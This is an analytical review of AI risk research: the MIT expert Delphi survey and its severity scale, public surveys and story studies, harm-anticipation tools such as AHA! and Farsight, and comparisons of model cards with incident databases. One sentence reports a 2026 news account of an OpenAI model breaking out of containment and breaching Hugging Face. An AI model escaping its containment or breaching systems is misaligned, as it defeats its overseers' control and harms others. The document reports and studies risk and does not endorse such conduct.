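The experts rated the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, but each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This meant that experts didn't have to guess about risks outside their field, but also that a different group rated each risk. If people who study weapons are more pessimistic than people who study toxic content, weapons will rank higher for that reason alone.

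### Five levels of severity

Saeri and colleagues gave the experts a scale that described each of its levels in ten areas of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
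| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy.

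For each risk, experts spread 100 points over the five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Unlike the impact score that Stahl and Eke used, this method lets raters show how unsure they are.

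According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, the team calculated each risk's mean severity by multiplying each severity level by its share of the points and adding up the products. This average can hide differences in how the points were spread across the levels.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
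| Expert A | 5 | 15 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 3.40 |
| Expert B | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 3.40 |

For Expert A the sum is (0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.40. For Expert B it is (0.60 × 3) + (0.40 × 4) = 3.40. Expert A sees a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, while Expert B rules it out.

The chart also summarises each expert's ratings as the combined chance of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm. Expert B is more worried by this measure, at 100% compared with 80% for the other expert.

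If both experts have financial losses in mind, Expert A's expected loss is far larger. A 20% chance of losing at least $100 billion is an expected loss of at least $20 billion, while Expert B's is at most about $4.1 billion, even if every severe case costs the full $10 billion. The mean doesn't reflect this difference because it treats the levels as evenly spaced, when each financial threshold is at least 100 times the one before. Multiplying ratings on ordinal scales is unreliable for the same reason. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the more useful of the study's two main results.

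### The highest-rated risks

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
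| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

These five risks had the highest mean severity, but their order means little because the top and bottom of the table differ by only 0.05 points and the intervals for catastrophe overlap. The intervals cover only variation among raters, so they would not reveal an error that most of the panel shared.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining these figures into a total because the categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what a system can do, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own goals. An AI system that helped someone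 make a bioweapon would belong under both. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but this calculation would count disasters that fall under both categories twice.

Competitive dynamics, the race between developers or countries, causes a different kind of overlap. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Experts treated such risks in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it could lead to, for example, autonomous weapons that threaten people far from any battlefield. Another gave a lack of transparency a low chance of causing harm because they counted its consequences under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but a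 risk's average rating depends partly on how many of its raters took each one.

### What mitigation would change

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Even with these mitigations, they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

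Environmental harm and inequality were not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. They moved up the ranking because the experts thought affordable measures would do little about them. One pointed out that large models will keep using energy, and another that inequality is deeply rooted in the economy. The experts were more hopeful about competition between developers. One suggested that AI companies could set up a mutual insurer, whose members would police one another and share safety research.

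These figures are weak evidence that mitigation would work. Saeri and colleagues described the measures in a single sentence because they feared that details would anchor the experts on particular numbers. They accept that the experts may have imagined different policies. A risk that starts at 21% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 11%. One panel member wondered whether people were simply subtracting a round 5 or 10 points. The largest falls in the chance of catastrophe, of 8 to 10 points, are consistent with that suspicion.

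### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. They rated users and "affected stakeholders" (who include members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions) as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave the main responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. They considered information, finance and national security the most exposed of 14 economic sectors.

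Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median and most chose the median itself. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This gap exists even though the one-point requirement is easier to meet in the middle of the scale, where it allows three different answers, than at the top, where it allows only two.

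The responsibility ratings are harder to interpret because each combines whether someone ought to act, whether they can, and whether they contribute to the harm. In the Avianca case, Castel held the lawyers responsible for the invented precedents. The panel gave users at most moderate responsibility for any risk, and gave developers more. These views are compatible because Castel was deciding who had broken the rules in one case, while the panel was considering who should prevent such cases.

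Some disagreements remained after three rounds. One expert rated regulators as minimally responsible for fraud, arguing that they hold others to account, as judges do, and that nobody blames judges for crimes. Another thought governance bodies were more responsible than companies. Saeri and colleagues regard such disputes as largely about values, so further data would not settle them. The panel included very few developers, who might have answered differently.

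### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". This opening is misleading because the study also counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies, and its percentages do not separate deaths from financial losses. The article gives the full definition further down.

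The financial threshold is also lower than it sounds, because several experts treated it as a total for the five years, and their comments put it at $20 billion a year. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than this. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, their lost pay would reach the threshold, even if society was flourishing.

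An expert who believed the claim about cyberattacks and counted losses this way should have put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic". The average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, so most raters must have doubted the claim or pictured a single enormous disaster. The average probably combines answers to different questions.

The scale also equates very different harms. At the top level, a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and permanent authoritarian rule all count the same, though Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Lower down, election interference with widespread misinformation is "minor", the same as a loss of $10,000. Two experts who expected the same future could therefore rate it differently because one thought first of money and the other of democracy.

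Saeri and colleagues reply that they needed a common scale to compare 24 risks and adapted the best scales they could find. They think agreeing on which harms are equally bad would require a separate Delphi study. This is a fair reason to use a scale, but it doesn't make the equivalences more accurate.

The gap between the severe and catastrophic levels, from $10 billion to $100 billion, was easier to avoid. In a pilot test, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion. Participants thought this was too low because some kinds of damage already exceeded it every year, so the team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss in between.

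An expert who gives a $50 billion loss a 20% chance could put those 20 points under either the severe or the catastrophic level. The choice would change the expert's chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points and the mean severity by 0.2, which is four times the difference between the first and fifth risks in the ranking. Saeri and colleagues argue that another level would have made the survey more tiring, but they could instead have extended the severe level to $100 billion.

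### Harms that do not fit the scale

Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity. But it ranked eighth when all 272 experts chose up to three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their own field especially striking, or may care about things the scale does not capture.

The wording of the scale suggests that it misses some concerns, since it has no area for lost skills, loneliness or psychological distress. One expert who chose overreliance described a gradual erosion of judgement that would be hard to reverse. It is hard to say whether that would cost $1 million or $10 billion, so the severity ranking probably understates such slow harms, which also tend to be missing from incident databases.

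The experts named weapons and cyberattacks most often as a top concern, but only 26.8% of them chose this risk. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the experts evidently shared some priorities.

The scale does not cover harm to AI systems. The repository includes a category for the welfare and rights of AI systems that might be able to suffer, so the team told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult. Some rated possible suffering by AI, while others rated the harm that people might do to themselves by wrongly believing that AI can suffer. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to worry about, but thought the remaining possibility might involve far more suffering than all factory farming to date. The scale cannot express that view because experts can only spread 100 points over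 five levels.

Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against taking its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. They still include it when they report that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.

They also accept that the study probably undercounts harm to animals. The environmental column mentions endangered and extinct species but not the suffering of individual animals. If farmers used AI to keep more chickens in worse conditions, an expert would have no obvious place to record the harm, because no species would be at risk.

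### How far to trust the percentages

People are well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happens. Checking this requires many predictions with known outcomes, and the outcomes of the experts' predictions won't be known until 2030.

The estimates may be too high. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, and each panel member rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues reply that forecasters without specialist knowledge could not tell 24 technical risks apart. That may justify using specialists to rank the risks, but it is a weaker reason to rely on their percentages.

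Other estimates are of little use for comparison. Earlier surveys mostly asked about the danger of AI as a whole, so they contain no comparable ranking. Participants in forecasting tournaments estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one of these tournaments counted only events with more than 800 million deaths as catastrophes.

Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with forecasting platforms, citing a question on the website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. They find the estimates broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude", which for a risk rated at 10% would allow anything from 1% to 100%.

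Slattery told Burnham that the study shows what experts think deserves attention and does not predict that these things will definitely happen. The paper likewise describes its percentages as a summary of beliefs and not as calibrated frequencies. But it also uses them as if they were calibrated when it says that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Slattery's colleague Neil Thompson does the same in the press release, where he compares the figures with the standards for nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those industries can base their estimates on tests and long accident records. The panel's ratings are a good reason to investigate these risks urgently, but they do not show that any particular risk exceeds a safety limit.

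It is also unclear how much of the danger comes from AI. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered all causes and not just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may be involved in the risks without having increased them.

A panel member raised a similar problem with a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. The expert did not know whether to count all these deaths or only those that would not have happened with another test, which the patients might not be able to afford. The second number matters more to anyone deciding whether to restrict an AI system, but the survey had no question about it.

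Some estimates may also be too low because they date from 2025. During the survey, one expert doubted that any AI system available to the public could form its own goals. In July 2026 Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey over time, which would show how much such events change the experts' estimates.

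## Harms and benefits imagined by the public and by language models

The experts in the Delphi study rated members of the public as highly vulnerable to nearly every AI risk, but the study did not ask the public for its views. Other researchers have done so, using surveys and short stories about the future. Some also use language models, which can list hundreds of possible harms in minutes for developers who have never thought about the subject.

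### Why ask people who are not experts

One American survey participant wanted AI to plan meals that met their family's dietary needs. That person knows better than most AI researchers how a mistake in the plan would affect the family. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) argue more generally in *Anticipating Impacts* that experts' forecasts are prone to bias and that lay people can foresee side effects in everyday life.

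Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, add that a chatbot has no fixed purpose, so a small panel cannot foresee everything people will do with it. They also cite research showing that inventors tend to be too optimistic about their own AI systems, even ones that perform poorly.

Lay people will also have to live with many of the effects of generative AI, which is a reason to consult them, however much moral weight their preferences should have in the final decision.

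### Particip-AI

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States for *Particip-AI*, recruiting from five ethnic groups and two age groups. Participants read about "Tech-X", which resembled ChatGPT, and "Tech-X 10", an imagined successor five to ten years in the future that had expert knowledge. They listed tasks for each and picked the one they thought AI would change most.

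For that task, they described the benefits, the harm if someone misused the technology, and the harm if it worked badly. They rated the size of each effect on an eight-point scale. Then they imagined that nobody ever used AI for the task and described the good and bad effects. Finally, they said whether developers should go ahead, and 83% said yes.

When participants thought about misuse, 33% mentioned economic effects and 35% social or psychological ones, such as manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health. When they thought about poor performance, 34% mentioned economic effects and 30% physical ones, such as injury after a wrong diagnosis.

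Participants raised several harms that Mun and colleagues found missing or less detailed in expert lists, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions such as the medical profession, and stalled progress. Participants seldom mentioned environmental harm or the working conditions of people who prepare training data, both of which experts discuss. A catalogue based on only one of these groups would therefore miss or understate some harms.

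The ratings are less reliable than the list. Stalled progress received the highest average rating for harm from misuse, 7.5 out of 8, but only 2% of participants (about six people) mentioned it. Those who thought of it unprompted may also have cared most about it. The percentages are also approximate, because GPT-4 coded about three-quarters of the written answers and agreed only moderately with human coders on some questions.

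### Stories set a few years ahead

In a 2023 study, Kieslich and colleagues asked residents of EU countries to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years. Writing a story required participants to decide who does what to whom. The researchers analysed 119 stories, of which 35 were by news consumers, 41 by content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 by people working in information technology.

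All three groups wrote about job losses, errors, and readers who can no longer tell fact from fiction. Only news consumers described media fatigue and confusion from contradictory sources, and only technology workers described hacked systems and threats to free expression. Copyright also came up only in the consumers' stories, although content creators have more to lose. Each group wrote about 40 stories, so a harm's absence is weak evidence that the group doesn't worry about it.

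The 2024 study covered personal chatbots and let writers choose whether to describe good or bad effects. Kieslich and colleagues analysed 106 stories by people in the United States. A story could describe more than one kind of effect.

| | Effects on individuals | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Undesirable | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

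Writers imagined chatbots that encouraged lonely people, saved time at work or helped someone learn, but they seldom imagined a better society. This may be partly because one character's success is easier to narrate than an improvement to society, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since 26 writers described damage to society.

Most writers worried more about people relying on chatbots that worked well than about chatbots malfunctioning. They described lost creativity, weaker critical thinking and less human contact. One writer expected people to abandon religion, and another expected isolation to lower the birth rate. Several writers asked what should remain human, a question that has no obvious place in the many catalogues that focus on tangible, measurable risks.

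The stories are not forecasts. In both studies, the researchers offered a bonus for the best 10% of stories and judged them partly on creativity, which rewards dramatic plots. They also asked for believable stories, but a believable story can still be improbable, because each added detail makes it more vivid and its exact sequence of events less likely. Kieslich and colleagues accept that some scenarios may be unrealistic and suggest using them to decide where to look first.

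Some participants may also have used a chatbot to write their stories. In the 2024 study, the researchers contacted 16 writers whose stories a detection program had flagged as probably machine-written, and 14 withdrew without disputing the finding. Language models have improved since, so keeping machine-written stories out of such a study would probably be harder now.

### What predicts the public's overall verdict

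Fixed questions make survey answers easier to compare. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner and colleagues gave members of the public 71 statements about AI, such as that it will drive cars or that criminals will misuse it. Participants rated how much they expected each development, how risky and useful it seemed, and whether they felt positive or negative about it overall.

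Misuse by criminals, supervision of private life and AI that determines warfare received the highest risk ratings. Medical diagnosis, innovation and better health received the highest benefit ratings. On scales centred on zero, the average risk rating was +35% and the average benefit rating was −5%. Medical diagnosis scored +32% for benefit, below the average risk rating.

Across the 71 statements, both ratings correlated strongly with the overall verdict, at +0.90 for benefit and −0.80 for risk (1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation). Benefit alone accounts for about 82% of the variation in the verdict between statements, and risk alone for 64%. These shares overlap because people tended to see less benefit where they saw more risk. The published correlations imply that the two ratings together account for about 96% of the variation, with benefit weighted roughly one and a half times as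 heavily as risk.

These correlations do not prove that people weigh risks against benefits to reach a verdict. Someone may rate AI in warfare as risky and useless because they dislike the idea. The correlations also compare statements rather than people, and individuals may differ much more.

How strongly participants expected a development was almost unrelated to how risky they found it (+0.15) or how they felt about it overall (+0.05). They therefore seem to have rated how bad a development would be regardless of its likelihood, so a compiler should not treat their scores as estimates of expected harm.

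Mun and colleagues got a different result when they tested which ratings predicted whether a participant wanted a use of AI to be developed. The best predictor was the harm the participant expected if nobody developed it, with a coefficient of 0.27. The expected benefits of not developing it (−0.20) and of developing it (0.16) were the next best predictors. The two ratings of harm from developing it, which correspond to what most catalogues list, had coefficients of −0.08 and −0.12, too small to rule out chance.

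The two studies are compatible because Brauner and colleagues chose the statements in their study, including some that few people would welcome, whereas participants in Particip-AI chose their own task and mostly approved of it. General attitudes probably matter as well. Among participants who rejected their chosen use, 55% also thought Tech-X should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants.

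The Particip-AI result suggests a question that most catalogues omit: what would people do without the tool? Of two participants who considered AI that helps with grocery shopping, one opposed it because people without it would have to go out and meet others, an objection that a list of the tool's malfunctions would not include.

The public's concerns about criminal misuse and warfare resemble the weapons and cyberattacks near the top of the Delphi ranking. The public and the experts differ more on dependence. The Delphi panel ranked overreliance 20th of 24 risks by severity, while 26% of Particip-AI participants named less dependence on technology as a benefit of leaving a use undeveloped, the most common answer. Part of this gap arises because the Delphi scale omitted lost skills and loneliness, which lay participants could describe in their own words.

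### AHA!, a grid of unfinished scenarios

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI". The tool starts with a grid that has a row for each person or group an AI system could affect and a column for each way it could go wrong. For each cell, it writes a short unfinished scenario. In a hiring example, the reader imagines being an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and completes a sentence about how this may harm them. Both paid online workers and a language model write the endings.

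The researchers tried this on five uses of AI, including hiring, loans and disease diagnosis. They collected 4,113 answers from 98 workers and GPT-3, and judged only 7% of them to be nonsense or not a harm. Most of the rejected answers came from people.

For hiring, the workers' answers covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per affected group, and GPT-3's covered 10.9. Together they covered 13.6, so about 8.4 kinds appeared in both sets, and each source added only two or three that the other missed.

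Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people and the model together produce a more diverse list than either alone. But a combined list always covers at least as many kinds of answers as either of its parts, and this one drew on about twice as many answers as either. Asking twice as many workers might have increased diversity just as much, but the researchers did not test that.

Nine specialists in responsible AI also looked at the results, and all nine found sensible harms that they doubted they would have thought of themselves. One had forgotten the stress on people who moderate online content. Some worried that the tool replaces thinking up harms with reading through hundreds of them. Others wanted developers to think of harms themselves first and use the tool only as a check.

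The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is several generations old and all five systems classified people or content and did not generate anything. In *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) also complain that the AHA! paper gives limited insight into how the tool works internally, and they built their own version as an open experiment.

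### Farsight, step by step

Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) shows possible harms while someone is still building an AI application. The paper illustrates this with an invented user, Rosa, the only English teacher at a school in Vietnam, who wants a tool that gives students feedback on their essays.

1. Rosa writes instructions for a language model and runs them. Farsight converts her text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database. A warning symbol shows how many reports are similar.
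2. She clicks the symbol and sees headlines about AI in education. Most are about students who cheat, not teachers who mark essays.
3. A language model suggests ways people might use her tool, sorted into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. It adds a possible harm to each, such as students feeling that their teacher's feedback is not personal.
4. Rosa opens a diagram that branches from her tool to its uses, then to the people affected, then to the harms. She rates the lack of personal feedback as very severe and deletes a suggestion that teachers will lose their jobs. She also adds a harm of her own, that checking the machine's feedback may take longer than marking the essays.
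5. She decides that the harms outweigh the convenience, stops building the tool, and saves the diagram to discuss with colleagues.

The warning symbol is based on resemblance to past news, which is a poor measure of danger. A lawyer building a tool to find precedents today would probably see reports about invented court cases. In early 2022, before the Avianca filing, that lawyer would have seen few or none, although the risk already existed.

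### More harms, but not clearly better ones

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 employees of a large technology company, mostly software engineers and product managers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a program that detects toxic text. Fourteen people used Farsight for this task, fourteen used a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and fourteen used a written guide based on existing advice. Finally, all participants listed harms of an article summariser, again without help.

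| Aid used in the middle task | Average change in the number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The gains for both versions of Farsight were statistically significant. At first, most participants looked for harms by starting from technical faults, but afterwards more of them started from who would use the product and why. The last task came straight after the middle one, so the experiment cannot show whether this habit lasts.

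In a separate comparison, 28 participants used both the guide and one version of Farsight, and listed about four more harms with Farsight. That result is less impressive because participants could select harms the model had written when using Farsight, but had to think of every harm themselves when using the guide.

Seven specialists, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms for likelihood and severity. Three of them rated each harm, without knowing which aid it came from. The average ratings did not differ significantly between the aids, and Wang and colleagues conclude that quality stayed the same.

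The raters disagreed too much to support that conclusion. Their agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. For example, three raters scored the likelihood of one entry, that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, as 1, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference in quality. The trial supports the claim that people found more harms, but it doesn't show whether those harms were better or worse.

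A longer list can also have drawbacks. Some participants felt anxious because Farsight showed them problems without offering solutions, and one warned that people have a limited "empathy quota". The researchers later added links to safety resources.

### Newer tools and the problem of repetition

Farsight's trial used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, so it doesn't show how well current models draft descriptions of harms. Newer tools have the same basic design. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) presents one that uses GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to add risks to a group's shared whiteboard. The model's instructions call for specific entries, such as a system that rates CVs with non-English names as lower quality, and rule out vague ones, such as "Creates bias in the system".

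The same instructions make the model label every risk with one of six categories from DeepMind's taxonomy. This keeps the results tidy, but the model has no category for a risk that DeepMind's researchers did not foresee.

RiskRAG, a tool described by Rao and colleagues, bases its suggestions more directly on existing records. It combines ExploreGen, which proposes uses of AI and sorts them by risk level under the EU's AI Act, with a search of the AI Incident Database and of model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. But when Rao and colleagues examined 64,116 model cards with sections on risk, they found that 96% of those sections were exact copies of others, so a warning may appear often only because developers pasted it.

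Repetition is harder to detect when a model is repeating its training text. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes models given extra training on harms reported in the news. The researchers judged the models' output on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. A model could score well on all four criteria by rewording a familiar news story. The criteria also don't measure how often a harm would occur.

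Whether repetition matters depends on the reader. While designing Farsight, Wang and colleagues consulted six people without responsible AI expertise, none of whom usually thought about harms when writing instructions for a model. Even a well-known harm could be new to them, so a tool that points it out is useful. The same suggestion gives someone compiling a catalogue neither a new entry nor independent support for an existing one.

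A model's answer also doesn't show that a harm is likely, because these tools prompt the model for harms, and it will describe some whether or not any are probable. For *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), researchers told GPT-4 to write stories set in 2029 about the damage generative AI does to the news, and to leave the damage unresolved. They had 234 people rate the stories for plausibility and severity, among other things. Such ratings can show which stories readers find convincing, but fluent writing can make a rare event seem plausible.

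Compilers could check some of these predictions later. In 2023, Europeans wrote stories set in 2028 for Kieslich and colleagues. A researcher could compare the harms in those stories, and in a list drafted by a model of the same period, with incidents that happened after the model's training ended. Matches would show that people or models can anticipate harms they have not read about, but not how likely those harms are.

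## Where the sources agree and disagree

Risk lists built from different evidence are hard to compare because each has its own categories. Rao and colleagues therefore sorted three sources into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They used the repository as a record of what researchers expect, and the AI Incident Database, with 869 incidents up to January 2025, as a record of what has happened. They built the third source, the AI Model Risk Catalog, from the model cards that developers publish on Hugging Face. Earlier catalogues had largely left out the views of developers, who often know best how their own models fail.

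### From 461,181 model cards to 2,863 risks

In July 2024 Hugging Face held 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a card. Rao and colleagues found sections on subjects such as limitations, bias or misuse in 64,116 of the cards, or 14%. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's request for information about risks unanswered, and another 1,465 offered little more, such as a pointer to a different card. The other 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, but much of the text was copied.

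When several cards had the same text, the researchers kept only the most downloaded, which left 2,672 cards. OpenAI's GPT-4o then extracted the risks and rewrote each one as a short phrase, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". This produced 3,588 risks, which the researchers reduced to 2,863 by merging similar ones by hand. Some are still too vague to use, such as "makes mistakes".

The catalogue draws on about 0.6% of the cards. Most developers wrote no risk section of their own, and those who did are probably more careful than the rest, so the catalogue shows what conscientious developers worry about. The share of cards with any risk section had fallen from 17% to 14% since 2022, perhaps because many newer models are adaptations of older ones.

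GPT-4o also sorted the risks into categories. It classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it appeared at least twice. The results matched human coding for 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and for 83% of the MIT repository, where human coders had already assigned the categories. The researchers later reviewed the whole catalogue and found less than 1% of it misclassified, but reviewers are likely to accept a plausible label, so 84% is the safer estimate of accuracy.

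The errors also followed a pattern in the repository test, where the model put 32 risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that human coders had placed elsewhere. Such errors could skew the comparison between sources, because the model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents, while humans labelled the researchers' risks. If the model made similar errors with the incidents, it may have raised their shares for malicious use and misinformation by about three percentage points each, although errors in the other direction would reduce the effect.

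### Three sources in seven categories

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, together with system failures | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
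| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The researchers' column comes from an older version of the repository, which had 967 entries, but the shares have hardly changed since Slattery and colleagues expanded it. The current version has nearly twice as many entries on system failures as on discrimination.

The risks developers warn about and the incidents reported overlap most in these two categories, which make up 81% of the risks and 51% of the incidents, so what developers warn about does happen. Rao and colleagues write that malicious use and misinformation account for the largest share of incidents, but by their own figures the two together make up only 35%.

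The researchers say they counted all 37,401 mentions, including copies, to get the developers' percentages for the comparison. Yet they report the same main percentages for the 2,863 distinct risks. That would be a surprising coincidence, since some warnings appear in thousands of cards and others in one, so it is unclear whether 44% means that developers think of many kinds of bias or that they often paste the same warning about it.

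Broad categories can make sources look more alike than they are. Privacy and security has fairly similar shares among researchers (12%) and incidents (8%), but researchers divide their attention equally between leaks of private information and attacks on AI systems, while leaks account for 7% of incidents and attacks for only 1%. The "system failures" category is even broader. It includes a warehouse robot that injured workers by bursting a can of bear spray, as well as AI with dangerous capabilities, the risk that the Delphi panel considered most likely to end in catastrophe. Slattery and colleagues report that the average framework in the repository's 2024 version covered 67% of the seven domains, but in the 2026 version the typical framework covers only a third of the 24 subdomains.

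The sources also cover different technologies. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while the incidents involve every kind of AI, including the warehouse robot and an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. A comparison limited to generative AI would probably show a larger gap on malicious use, which Li and colleagues found in about 40% of generative AI incidents.

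### Slow social harms

Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of researchers' entries but only 4% of incidents. Either researchers worry too much about harms that seldom happen, or the incident database cannot record them. Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the researchers' concern "forward-thinking".

The database misses slow harms, such as a gradual fall in translators' pay, so the 4% is uninformative. But the 18% could still be too high, for example if risk frameworks repeat one another, as Hagendorff found in the literature on generative AI. Checking this would require evidence from outside both sources, such as tax records of translators' earnings or electricity readings from data centres.

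Part of the gap comes from what the category covers. Concentrated power, inequality, devalued work and environmental damage account for about 12 of the 18 percentage points. The rest must come from races between developers and failures of governance, which mostly do damage by making other harms more likely. If a company rushes out a self-driving car to beat a rival and the car hits a cyclist, a coder would probably record a system failure, so the race would not appear in the incident shares.

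Each of the four harms accounts for only 0.1% to 0.3% of the risks developers list. For inequality, they have a reasonable excuse, because a model card describes a single model. Someone who adapts a small model to label holiday photos cannot say what it will do to employment, since any effect would come from thousands of models together. But a developer can measure how much electricity it took to train a model, so leaving out energy use looks more like a blind spot.

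### Fraud

Malicious use accounts for 22% of incidents but only 4% of the risks developers list. Most of these incidents fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up 15% of all incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

Developers seem to overlook how people could misuse their models. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which is accurate but doesn't mention that someone could use such a face to pose as somebody else. An entry in the MIT repository about the same ability explains that criminals already use invented people as false identities.

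However, the mix of models explains some of the gap. A program that sorts customer reviews is of little use to a fraudster, so its developer has no reason to mention fraud. Models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, account for about 2% of the risks in the catalogue but 14% of those about malicious use. Developers are evidently more likely to think of misuse when a model is easy to misuse. The share of the catalogue's risks that involve malicious use also quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, as more models began to handle images and other media.

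The incident database may also overrepresent fraud. A scam has a date, a victim and often a sum of money, so it is easy to report as news. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the same database by the purpose of the AI system, lists making deepfake videos as the most common purpose. This is good evidence that deepfakes often cause harm, but weak evidence that they cause more harm than, say, software that wrongly refuses people welfare payments without telling them why.

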